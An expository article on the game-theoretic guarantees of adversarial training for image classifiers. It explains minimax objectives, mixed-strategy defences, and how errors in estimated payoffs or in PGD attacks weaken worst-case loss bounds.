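# Guarantees of adversarial training when attacks and losses are estimated imperfectly

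## What is the game, and what does a worst-case guarantee promise?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into cats and trucks. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until it makes few mistakes on examples with known labels. In 2013 researchers reported that accurate networks can misclassify images that look, to a person, the same as images they classify correctly. The images differ only by a slight change to the pixels, chosen to mislead the network. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

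Adversarial training, the standard defence, fits a model to minimise its loss (a number for how wrong the output is) on inputs that an attack has altered to make that loss high. Theorists describe this as a game between a defender, who picks the model, and an attacker, who picks the alterations. The game yields a guarantee that the finished model's average loss under attack will not exceed a certain figure. That figure is exact only if the defender knows which alterations are possible, finds the worst of them every time, and measures the loss that matters. In practice the defender estimates all three, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which estimates are wrong and by how much.

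### The objective

The attack set S(x) contains every altered version of the input x that the attacker may use. The attack budget ε is the size of the largest alteration in that set. For images, a common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel by at most eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later work took over:

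min over θ of W(θ), where W(θ) = E [ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(θ, x′, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters. The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct label, drawn at random from the distribution P of inputs that the model will meet in use, and E is the average over such draws. The function ℓ(θ, x′, y) gives the model's loss on the altered input x′ when the correct label is y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed alteration that raises the model's loss most. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss, W(θ), and the model with those parameters is called the minimax model. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type back through robust optimisation, the mathematics of planning for the worst case, to the statistician Abraham Wald.

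Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of examples, an attack algorithm searches S(x) for a damaging x′, and the training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the examples found. The fast gradient sign method, the search that needs the least computation, calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort and, whenever a step leaves the attack set, returns to the nearest point inside it.

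### The game in a two-by-two table

Each pairing of a defender's choice with an attacker's choice has a payoff, which is the defender's expected loss. The game is zero-sum because the attacker gains what the defender loses.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defender D2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose D1 and D2 are two trained models, and A1 and A2 are two ways of altering images. D1 always withstands A1 and always fails against A2, while D2 does the opposite. A defender's worst-case loss is the largest number in its row, so W(D1) = W(D2) = 1, and neither model alone gives a useful worst-case guarantee.

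The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If it uses D1 with probability p and D2 otherwise, its expected loss is 1 − p against A1 and p against A2. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.5, where both equal 0.5. The attacker can guarantee an expected loss of 0.5 against either model by mixing its two attacks equally, so 0.5 is the value of the game. The two equal mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own.

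Regret measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. A player's regret is the amount it could gain by switching to its best reply while the other player's strategy stays fixed. Suppose the defender uses D1 with probability 0.7 and the attacker mixes equally. The expected loss is still 0.5, but the attacker could raise it to 0.7 by switching to A2, so the attacker's regret is 0.2. The defender's regret is zero because every choice gives an expected loss of 0.5 against an equal mixture. Exploitability is the largest regret of any player, here 0.2. It is zero at an exact equilibrium, and a pair of strategies with small exploitability is an approximate equilibrium.

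Exploitability also limits how far the defender's worst-case loss can be above the value of the game. The two regrets add up to the defender's worst-case loss minus the lowest loss that any defender could achieve against the attacker's current mixture. That lowest loss cannot exceed the value of the game, so the defender's worst-case loss is above the value by at most the sum of the regrets, which is at most twice the exploitability.

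### What the guarantee says exactly

A deployed model with parameters θ has an expected loss of at most W(θ) against any attacker whose altered inputs all stay inside the attack set.

The guarantee holds because, for each example, the loss on the attacker's chosen x′ cannot exceed the maximum over S(x), and averaging over examples preserves the inequality. This does not require equilibrium: the model need not be the minimax model, and an attacker who plays suboptimally only does less damage. The defender in the table with p = 0.7 has a valid guarantee of 0.7, although 0.5 would be better. To state a guarantee, the defender must know W(θ) or an upper bound on it. A proven upper bound on W(θ) for a given model is called a certificate.

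This requirement is hard to meet because running an attack gives only a lower bound on W(θ), and a guarantee needs an upper bound. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks in their tests. If the loss counts errors, W(θ) for that model is at least about 0.54, up to sampling error, but the attacks cannot rule out a value of 0.6 or 0.8.

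The guarantee also holds only on average over the distribution P. A worst-case error rate of 1% can mean that the model always fails on one image in a hundred, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those. The guarantee also covers only attacks in the attack set. The first version of the abstract of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry and colleagues, described a security guarantee against "any adversary". The later conference version changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries", which is what the mathematics supports.

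### Why the order of moves matters

In the two-by-two table without mixing, the loss depends on who commits first. If the defender commits to D1, the attacker answers with A2 and the loss is 1, whereas if the attacker commits to A1, the defender answers with D1 and the loss is 0. In any such game, the loss when the attacker moves first (max-min) is at most the loss when the defender moves first (min-max). Min-max is normally the relevant number for a deployed model, because the weights are fixed and a cautious defender assumes that the attacker has a copy and plenty of time to work on it.

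Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, show what goes wrong when a defender reasons as if it moved second. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at four budgets. The error rate rose from 2.6% on clean images to 44.6% at the smallest budget and 98.5% at the largest. They then retrained the network on those adversarial images with correct labels, and the error against them fell to between 1.0% and 1.7%. But a new attack computed on the retrained network succeeded again, and this cycle continued through many of the 80 rounds they ran. The 1.0% error was only one cell of the table, while the guarantee concerns the maximum of the row. In the small table, the same procedure never ends, because the attacker answers D1 with A2, the defender answers A2 with D2, the attacker answers D2 with A1, and the defender answers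 A1 with D1.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that this chase occurs in binary classification as well as in small tables. In their game, no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack is an equilibrium. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture with a strictly lower worst case. To build the mixture, they find the best attack on the classifier, then the best classifier against that attack, and choose between the two classifiers at random, with most of the weight on the original.

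Both theorems require a small penalty on the attacker, either for the share of inputs it alters or for the average distance it moves them. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist. For example, when the two classes form overlapping bell curves with the decision boundary midway between them, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary as far as the budget allows, and the best boundary does not move.

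*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removes the penalty and lets both sides randomise. Its motivating example contains the two-by-two table. Half of the data points are at 0 and have label −1. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between positions −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. One classifier outputs "+1" only on the far left, and the other only on the far right.

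The attacker achieves an error rate of 1 against either classifier alone. It can always cause errors on the points at −1 and +1 by moving them to 0, where both classifiers output "−1". Moving the points at 0 to the left causes errors only in the first classifier, and moving them to the right causes errors only in the second, so the payoffs on these points are those of the table. A defender who picks a classifier by coin toss halves the loss on the points at 0, which make up half the data, so the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

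Their general theorem is that min-max equals max-min once the defender can randomise over classifiers, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The number of errors meets this condition for networks with continuous activation functions. An optimal attack always exists. An optimal mixture of classifiers may not, but the defender can get arbitrarily close to the optimal value, so approximate equilibria always exist. If the list of classifiers is finite, an exact equilibrium exists too. The attacker needs to randomise only when it commits first, because a deterministic attack does just as well against a defender whose mixture is already fixed.

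Closing the gap does not necessarily lower the loss, because a deterministic classifier is sometimes already optimal. Meunier and colleagues gave the example of sufficiently well separated classes, and said that the exact conditions under which randomness is needed were still unknown. For the practical case of a finite ensemble from which the defender draws one network per input, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) has since derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the ensemble to be useful.

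A simple inequality shows why conditions are needed. The worst-case loss of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its members' worst-case losses, because the attacker must use a single alteration against all of them. So a mixture is never worse than its worst member, but it may well be worse than its best. Pinot and colleagues measured 55% accuracy under attack for their two-network mixture on CIFAR-10, against 42% for one adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, then designed a better attack for mixtures, and under it ensembles built by the same method did worse than the single network. This does not contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which concerns exact best replies that no one computes for real networks. But the 13-point gain was measured with a weaker attack and did not hold in the worst case.

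A randomised defence has two further conditions. First, the attacker must not see the draw. In the table, an attacker who knows whether D1 or D2 will handle the next image gets 1 every time. Second, the 0.5 applies to a single attempt. If the defender draws afresh for each query, an attacker who can resubmit the same altered image k times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.5^k, which is 97% after five tries.

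With finite lists of defences and attacks, standard linear programming finds the equilibrium. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, did this for seven CIFAR-10 defences and voting combinations of them. They estimated each entry in the payoff table by averaging over sample images. Their mixture kept at least 63% accuracy against each attack they tested, compared with 45% for the best single defence. They interpret the 63% as the defender's minimum guaranteed utility. This is correct for the table they built, but the entries are estimates, and an attack outside the table can reduce accuracy further.

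### A case with an exact solution

There are settings in which one can write down both sides' best strategies. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, analyse a classifier f with two classes, where the sign of f(x) gives the label. The attacker adds a perturbation to the input and the defender adds another, each of Euclidean length at most ε. They assume a good deal:

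- The sign of f(x) is the true label, so the classifier makes no mistakes of its own.
- Around every data point the decision boundary is flat out to a distance of 2ε.
- The defender's shift v cannot depend on the input.
- Both players know the data distribution and each other's (possibly random) strategy.

Under these assumptions, the fast gradient attack, which moves x straight towards the boundary by the full ε, is the best reply to every defence. If f is linear near x, its value after both moves is f(x) plus one term for the attacker's perturbation and a separate term for the defender's perturbation v. The attacker's best choice therefore does not depend on v, and the players' best replies do not cycle.

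The defender's problem reduces to counting data points. For each shift v, let φ(v) be the share of points that keep their label under v whatever the attacker adds. The equilibrium defence draws at random from the shifts with the highest φ. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input before classifying it. Any single shift with the highest φ does equally well, so randomness doesn't improve the defence here. The error rate at equilibrium is 1 − φ(v*), where v* is one of these shifts.

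Pal and Vidal's experiments on pairs of MNIST digits fit their theory, though perhaps partly because of how they scored accuracy. They report what they call approximate accuracy, which relies on a linear model. By this measure, the fast gradient attack cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%. PGD cut it only to 71.9% without the defence, although PGD is usually the stronger attack against ordinary networks. This reversal probably reflects the linear model more than the behaviour of the networks.

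### Where error enters

For a real network nobody has the exact quantities that go into W(θ), and the gap can open in several places.

- The attack search may stop short of the true maximum, in which case the reported loss is lower than W(θ).
- The attack set may be wrong. Its budget may be too small, or it may omit a kind of alteration that attackers use. The defence that Hamm and Mehra optimised against gradient attacks was less robust to perturbations that a trained neural network produced. Nor does observing how inputs vary naturally settle what belongs in the set: Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model which natural shifts in the data do not imply.
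- The loss in training is usually a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, a smooth function that gradient methods can work with, while the defender cares about errors or about the harm they cause.
- The expectation runs over P, and the defender has only a finite sample from it. In the solved game of Pal and Vidal the resulting error shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) with n samples, but that game is unusually simple.
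- The attacker may want something other than the defender's maximum loss. W(θ) still bounds the damage as long as the alterations stay inside the set, but the minimax model may then be guarding against attacks that nobody intends to make.

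## How much of the guarantee is lost if every payoff is off by a bounded amount?

A defender can bound the effect of its estimation errors without knowing what causes them. If every estimated payoff is off by at most τ, then the worst-case loss the defender promises is too low by at most τ, and the model it picks is at most 2τ worse than the best one available.

### The bound and its proof

An attack is a rule that picks one allowed alteration for every input, and L(θ, a) is the payoff when attack a is used against model θ. The worst-case loss W(θ) is the largest L(θ, a) over all allowed attacks. A hat marks an estimate, so L̂(θ, a) is the estimated payoff and Ŵ(θ) is the largest estimated payoff against θ. The payoff error τ is the largest gap between L̂(θ, a) and L(θ, a) over all models and attacks.

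The defender sees only the estimates, so it picks the model θ̂ with the lowest Ŵ. Let θ* be the true minimax model, and let a* be the attack that does the most damage to θ̂ under the true payoffs.

1. W(θ̂) = L(θ̂, a*), by the choice of a*.
2. L(θ̂, a*) ≤ L̂(θ̂, a*) + τ, because no estimate is off by more than τ.
3. L̂(θ̂, a*) ≤ Ŵ(θ̂), because Ŵ(θ̂) is the largest estimated payoff against θ̂.

Together, these lines give W(θ̂) ≤ Ŵ(θ̂) + τ. A defender who computes a worst case of 0.40 and knows that τ is at most 0.05 can guarantee that the true worst case is at most 0.45. Two more lines compare θ̂ with the best achievable model.

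4. Ŵ(θ̂) ≤ Ŵ(θ*), because θ̂ has the lowest estimated worst case of all models.
5. Ŵ(θ*) ≤ W(θ*) + τ, because each estimated payoff against θ* is at most τ above the true one, and no true payoff against θ* exceeds W(θ*).

Hence W(θ̂) ≤ W(θ*) + 2τ. The argument doesn't require the loss to be smooth or convex, or the sets of models and attacks to be finite, so it applies to neural networks as well as small tables. If training stops early at a model whose estimated worst case is η above the lowest, line 4 gains an η and the bound becomes W(θ̂) ≤ W(θ*) + 2τ + η.

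The factor of 2 is unavoidable. Suppose two models have true worst-case losses of 0.30 and 0.50, and the defender estimates both at 0.40, so each estimate is off by τ = 0.10. Because the estimates are tied, the defender may pick the worse model. Its true loss is 0.20, or 2τ, above the other model's and τ above its own estimate, so neither half of the bound can be improved without further assumptions.

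The example requires errors in opposite directions. Line 2 uses τ only to cover an underestimate for the chosen model, and line 5 uses it only to cover an overestimate for the minimax model. If no estimate is more than u too low or more than o too high, the same proof bounds the excess by u + o. An error that is the same everywhere doesn't change which model the defender chooses, but it does make the guarantee wrong. For example, if every payoff is estimated exactly 0.10 too low, the defender still picks the minimax model, but the guaranteed figure is 0.10 too low.

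### One misread entry in the two-by-two table

The bound also holds for a defender who mixes models at random. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of table entries, so if each entry is off by at most τ, the average is too. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove this for any number of players. For example, the mixture of CIFAR-10 defences by Rathbun and colleagues had 63% accuracy in their estimated table. If every entry were within 2 percentage points of the truth, the mixture would keep at least 61% against every attack in the table, and no other mixture of the same defences could do more than 4 points better.

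The guarantee often weakens by much less than 2τ. In the two-by-two table from the previous section, D1 always fails against A2, so that entry is 1. Suppose the defender estimates it as 0.9 and gets the other three entries right.

| Estimated losses | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Defender D2 | 1 | 0 |

If the defender plays D1 with probability p, its estimated loss is 1 − p against A1 and 0.9p against A2. The defender minimizes the larger of these losses by making them equal, at p = 1/1.9, or about 0.526, which gives an estimated game value of about 0.474.

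In the true game, the loss against A1 is still 0.474, but the loss against A2 is p = 0.526. The true worst-case loss is therefore 0.526, which is 0.026 more than the 0.5 that a defender with the correct table would achieve. The bound allows a gap of up to 2τ = 0.2.

The damage is limited for two reasons. The defender plays D1 only about half the time, so a misreading of 0.1 in D1's row changes the expected loss by only about 0.05. The misreading also shifts p only slightly, and a small shift near the optimum adds little to the loss. If the defender misreads the entry as 1 − t, the damage is t/(2(2 − t)), which for small t is about a quarter of the error and an eighth of the bound.

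### The choice can jump while the loss barely moves

The bound limits the loss of the chosen model, but not how much the choice itself can change. Suppose model 1 has a true worst-case loss of 0.400 and model 2 has 0.402. With errors of 0.002, the defender could estimate these losses as 0.402 and 0.400. It would then switch from always using model 1 to always using model 2, but its true worst-case loss would rise by only 0.002. If the two models had the same true loss against every attack, every mixture would be equally good, yet the slightest error could make only one mixture look optimal.

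So the guarantee still holds when two models are nearly tied, but a near-tie does not show which defence is best. The two models may differ widely in other respects, such as accuracy on unaltered images, and τ does not bound those differences.

Equilibria are just as sensitive. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that small changes in payoffs can add or remove them. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) show this with a small experiment in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods for analysing games whose payoffs come from simulation. They generated 100 random auction games, each with three bidders and three strategies per bidder, for 27 combinations of strategies. With 100 samples per combination, many combinations that were not equilibria of the true game passed their test for an approximate equilibrium. These spurious equilibria gradually disappeared as the number of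 samples rose to 1,000.

### What happens to an equilibrium

If every estimated payoff is within τ of the true one, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player can gain more than 2τ by changing only its own strategy. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove this in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. When one player switches strategy, the estimated gain is at most zero, because the player starts at an equilibrium of the estimated game. The new strategy may be worth up to τ more than its estimate and the current one up to τ less, so the true gain is at most 2τ. This holds for any number of players, and the game need not be zero-sum.

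Tuyls and colleagues apply the result to three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. After 63 to 133 games between each pair, they conclude with probability at least 0.78 that every estimated win rate is within 15 percentage points of the true one. One version is an equilibrium of the estimated game. If the estimates are that accurate, the theorem implies that no other version can win more than 80% of its games against it, which is 30 points above the 50% that a copy would win.

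By symmetry, a program's win rate against its own copy is exactly 0.5, so only the rival's win rate can be misestimated, and the true ceiling is 65%. This direct argument gives a tighter bound than the general theorem, which also allows for error in the win rate against the copy.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues add the reverse direction, that every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated game. Every 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated game is in turn a 4τ-equilibrium of the true game. A list of all the 2τ-equilibria of the estimated game therefore includes every exact equilibrium of the true game, and every entry has a true regret of at most 4τ.

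In a zero-sum game, these regrets bound the defender's worst-case loss. Let p̂ be the defender's mixture and q̂ the attacker's, both computed from the estimates. As in the previous section, the two regrets add up to W(p̂) − min L(p, q̂), where the minimum is over all the defender's mixtures p. W(p̂) exceeds the value of the game by at most this sum.

The attacker's and defender's regrets add up to at most 2τ, because W(p̂) is at most v̂ + τ and the minimum is at least v̂ − τ, where v̂ is the estimated value. Adding their separate limits of 2τ would give 4τ, a looser limit than the direct proof gives. In the misread table, the attacker's regret is 0.025 and the defender's is 0.028, for a total of 0.053, and the actual excess is 0.026.

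### Which errors count

The 2τ bound treats all entries alike, although many of them may have no effect on the result. This is a practical problem in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026), which studies games between an attacker and a defender of a computer network. Estimating one payoff in these games takes many runs of a simulator, so the method simulates only the pairings that seem to matter for the equilibrium and uses a learned model to predict the rest. It deliberately leaves irrelevant payoffs inaccurate, but τ must still be large enough to cover the worst of those errors.

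Their remedy is a chain of four bounds on a player's regret, each looser than the one before. It holds for games in general, but here we apply it only to the attacker in a zero-sum game, whose payoff is the defender's loss. For each attack a, let e(a) be the estimated loss minus the true loss, averaged over the defender's models with the probabilities in p̂. Let m(a) be the average of the absolute errors, with the same probabilities. The chain, with its values for the misread table, is as follows.

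| Bound on the attacker's regret | Formula | Misread table |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | max over a of −e(a), plus the q̂-average of e(a) | 0.025 |
| Two-term | max over a of m(a), plus the q̂-average of m(a) | 0.080 |
| Strategy-weighted | 2 × max over a of m(a) | 0.105 |
| Uniform | 2τ | 0.200 |

The proof of the signed bound follows that of Tuyls and colleagues but keeps the exact errors. The true loss from attack a is its estimated loss minus e(a). Its estimated loss is at most that of q̂, because q̂ is a best reply in the estimated game. The estimated loss of q̂ is its true loss plus the q̂-average of e. The true loss from a therefore exceeds that of q̂ by at most the q̂-average of e minus e(a), which is the signed bound.

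Replacing each error by its absolute value can only increase the total, which gives the two-term bound. The strategy-weighted bound then follows because an average of m(a) cannot exceed its maximum. The uniform bound follows because m(a) is an average of numbers no larger than τ. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, its remaining regret must be added to all four bounds.

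In the misread table, the signed bound equals the attacker's true regret because A1 and A2 look equally good in the estimated game, which makes the proof's one inequality an equality.

The weights come from the opponent's strategy because a player's expected payoff is an average over what the opponent does. An error of any size about a model that the defender never uses can't change what any attack achieves against the defender's mixture. The sign of an error also matters. The attacker's regret is high if the defender has underestimated an alternative attack or overestimated the attacks that the estimated attacker already uses. Errors in the opposite direction reduce the bound.

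### An attack that the estimated attacker never plays

Attacks outside q̂ need accurate payoffs too. The errors that determine the attacker's regret are weighted by the defender's mixture, and the maximum is taken over every attack. An attack may be missing from q̂ because the defender has underestimated it.

Adding an attack, A3, and a defender, D3, to the original table shows the damage from estimation error. A3 succeeds 90% of the time against both D1 and D2, but the defender estimates its success rate at 10%. D3 loses 0.6 against every attack. All other estimates are correct.

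| True losses | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 (estimated 0.1) |
| D2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 (estimated 0.1) |
| D3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the estimated game, the defender mixes D1 and D2 equally, the attacker mixes A1 and A2 equally, and the value is a loss of 0.5. The attacker never plays A3, which seems to cause a loss of only 0.1, so the defender has no reason to use D3. In the true game, A3 causes a loss of 0.9 against the defender's mixture. Always playing D3, the best available strategy, would have limited the loss to 0.6. The estimated value is therefore 0.4 below the true worst-case loss, and the defender's mixture is 0.3 worse than D3.

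Lanier and colleagues prove that choosing measurements cleverly may not prevent this. Their learned model describes each strategy by a short numerical summary of its behaviour, and two strategies can share a summary but have very different payoffs. The proof constructs a weak attack with many measurements and a strong attack with the same summary. Any deterministic rule that uses only the summaries and past measurements can miss the strong attack unless it measures the whole table. The resulting exploitability does not shrink as the measurement budget approaches the size of the table. Choosing some measurements at random avoids the problem in the long run, because every pairing is eventually measured. Measuring every attack against the defender's current mixture also avoids it.

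### How many payoffs the defender must measure

The attacker's regret depends only on the payoffs of all attacks against the models the defender uses, and the defender's regret depends only on the payoffs of all models against the attacks the attacker uses. Errors in any other entry, however large, change neither regret. In the three-by-three table, the only such entry is D3 against A3.

The principle is older: Wellman and colleagues describe it as the standard way to confirm that a mixed strategy profile is an equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues turn it into a count. With n models of which the defender uses s, and n′ attacks of which the attacker uses s′, the number of payoffs to measure is

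n·s′ + n′·s − s·s′

The last term subtracts the pairings of used models with used attacks, which would otherwise be counted twice. If each side has 21 strategies and uses two, the count is 80 of 441 payoffs, or 18%. If each side uses 12, the count is 360, or 82%. The saving depends on how many strategies the equilibrium mixes, so a large table may need few measurements if its equilibrium mixes only a few.

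Because nobody knows which strategies the equilibrium uses before solving the game, the analyst solves the estimated game, measures any relevant payoffs that are still missing, and solves again. Lanier and colleagues prove that this stops after at most as many rounds as there are models and attacks combined. The procedure never requires measuring more than the full table of payoffs.

They tested the count on three artificial games with 21 strategies per side. One was a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide soldiers among battlefields. In the game that was easiest to predict, measuring the 80 relevant payoffs and predicting the rest gave an average exploitability of 0.017, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, while measuring all 441 gave 0.033. Measuring fewer payoffs worked better because the measurements were noisy, and the learned model averaged out some of the noise by fitting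 the simple pattern in this game's payoffs. In Blotto, where the payoffs followed no simple pattern, measuring 360 payoffs gave 0.062 and measuring all 441 gave 0.043.

### Which bounds a defender can compute

Lanier and colleagues tested how tight the chain is by comparing the bounds with actual exploitability in 240 runs on the same three games. The runs covered five measurement budgets, from 5% to 70% of the table, with 16 random starts for each game and budget. All the bounds held in every run when they included the solver's regret. Without that term, the signed bound failed in three Blotto runs, each time by less than the solver's regret.

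On average, the signed bound was 0.25 times the uniform bound, the two-term bound 0.33 times and the strategy-weighted bound 0.47 times. The median ratio of the bound to the actual exploitability was 2.3 for the signed bound and 11.4 for the uniform one. These runs somewhat favour the weighted bounds because the estimator's largest errors fall where the weights are zero. The weights would help less if the errors were spread evenly over the table.

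A defender cannot use these tighter figures as a guarantee, because every formula in the chain contains the difference between estimated and true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues could evaluate them only because they had built the games and knew the true payoffs. They acknowledge this when they report the runs, and call the bounds diagnostics. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say the same bounds are several times tighter than the uniform bound and can be computed when the true payoffs are unknown. The signed bound is the tighter one, but the bound that can be computed without the true payoffs is a different one, which they call the optimistic certificate.

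The optimistic certificate bounds each player's regret using worst-case values for unmeasured pairings. For the attacker's regret, the analyst sets the loss from each unmeasured pairing to the maximum, finds the attack with the highest loss against the defender's mixture, and subtracts the estimated equilibrium loss from that attack's loss. The defender's regret is bounded in the same way, with unmeasured alternatives set to the best possible result for the defender. The certificate is the larger of the two bounds plus an allowance for measurement noise and the solver's regret. The analyst must have measured every pairing of a used model with a used attack, and the bound holds with a probability the analyst fixes in advance.

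Filling in missing payoffs with the maximum payoff is safe because only underestimated alternatives and an overestimated equilibrium payoff create regret. An alternative set to the maximum can't be underestimated, and the equilibrium payoff is based on measurements.

This safety makes the certificate very loose. It held in all 48 runs in which Lanier and colleagues computed it, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it averaged about 0.94 in two of the games and 0.52 in Blotto, while the actual exploitability in those games averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. A certificate of 0.94 guarantees almost nothing. The allowance for noise added about 0.48 to each value, because each payoff was an average of only four simulator runs. More runs would shrink that allowance, but a certificate of 0.10 would take 101 runs per payoff in the two easier games.

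| Bound | Average size relative to 2τ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2τ | 1 | An upper limit on the error of every payoff |
| Strategy-weighted | 0.47 | The true payoffs |
| Two-term | 0.33 | The true payoffs |
| Signed | 0.25 | The true payoffs |
| Optimistic certificate | Not reported | Measurements of all pairings that the equilibrium uses |

Computing τ requires the true payoffs, but a defender can use the uniform bound with only an upper limit on τ. Sampling theory can provide that limit if the defender has measured every pairing. If a model predicted the payoffs for some pairings, no amount of data on the others can provide it without further assumptions.

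The optimistic approach also gives a direct upper bound on the worst-case loss W(p̂). The bound is the largest average loss over p̂ when every unmeasured attack is assigned a loss of 1, plus an allowance for noise. In the three-by-three example, a defender who had never measured A3 would obtain a bound of 1, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.5 from the defender's measurements. But a single unmeasured attack raises the bound to 1, and an image classifier faces far more possible alterations than anyone can measure one at a time. Certificates for such models have to use the structure of the network instead.

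### The payoff error is a maximum

In the proof of the central bound, τ has to cover the chosen model's error on its worst attack. Nobody knows in advance which model and attack these will be, so τ must be the maximum error over all pairings. A small average error is not enough. If 440 entries of a 441-entry table are exact and one is off by 0.8, the average error is below 0.002, but τ is 0.8. If the wrong entry is for a severe attack on a model that otherwise looks excellent, the defender will choose that model.

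Choosing the model with the lowest estimated loss makes an underestimate likely. Suppose 100 models all have a true worst-case loss of 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is unbiased, but the defender picks a model with the lowest one, which is almost certainly 0.4, and so promises a loss 0.1 below the true value. The τ bound still holds because it covers every model at once.

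An average does enter in one place. A payoff is an expected loss over inputs, so the estimated loss may be wrong on single images as long as the average for a given attack is right. The attacker limits how far such errors cancel, since it can choose a separate alteration for each image. For a fixed model θ with estimated loss ℓ̂, the largest underestimate over all attacks is

E [ max over x′ in S(x) of (ℓ(θ, x′, y) − ℓ̂(θ, x′, y)) ]

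τ is the average, over images, of the largest error among each image's allowed alterations. Suppose that for every image the estimated loss is exact on all alterations except one in a million, where it is 0.5 too low. The average error over alterations is then 0.0000005, but τ is 0.5. A test of 1,000 random alterations of an image would have about a 0.1% chance of including one where the estimate is wrong, whereas an attacker who follows the gradient of the true loss may reach one in a few steps.

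## What if the attack used in training misses the worst case?

Adversarial training needs the most damaging alteration of each image, but the defender has only the alteration that a search algorithm finds. The search can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. If the shortfall is at most δ for every model, the model the defender chooses is at most δ worse than the best one. This is half the bound for payoff errors of the same size that can go in either direction. But nobody can confirm this condition for a large neural network, and training sometimes ends at a model that violates it badly.

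### How projected gradient descent searches

PGD, the standard search, takes repeated gradient steps inside the attack set while the model's parameters stay fixed. With a budget of ε = 8/255, a typical run starts from the original image x or from a random allowed point. At each step, it recomputes the gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed amount, such as 2/255. After a set number of steps, often ten, it passes the final image x′ to the training update.

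Like any attack, PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. A ten-step run tests ten points, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with up to 17 allowed settings.

A search that follows the gradient can also stop at a lower peak. Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel, by up to 8 steps either way. The loss has a peak of 0.9 at +3 and a peak of 2.0 at −6, with the valley between them at −1. PGD starts from the original image at 0, climbs to the lower peak and stops, so its shortfall is 1.1. A uniformly random start has a 7/16 probability of landing left of the valley, where PGD climbs to the higher peak, so five independent starts all miss that peak about 6% of the time. For a real image, nobody knows how many peaks the loss has.

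Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, analyse a version of the search with infinitely small steps. This version is guaranteed only to reach a critical point, where the gradient is zero or, at the edge of the attack set, where no allowed move raises the loss to first order. That point may be a saddle, from which the loss still rises in some directions. Linear models are the exception because their loss either only rises or only falls across each pixel's range, so a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the exact maximum.

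### What a bounded shortfall costs

Let Ŵ(θ) be the average loss that the attack finds on model θ, and suppose W(θ) − Ŵ(θ) is at most δ for every model. The defender picks the model θ̂ with the lowest Ŵ, and θ* is again the minimax model.

No attack can find a loss above the maximum, so the allowance for overestimates in the previous section's bound for errors in opposite directions is zero, and the bound becomes W(θ̂) ≤ W(θ*) + δ. If the attack finds a loss of 0.40 on the chosen model and δ is 0.05, that model's true worst-case loss is between 0.40 and 0.45. No model has a worst-case loss below 0.40, because the attack finds at least that much on every model. The shortfall is an average over images, so an attack that misses an error on one image in twenty has a shortfall of only 0.05.

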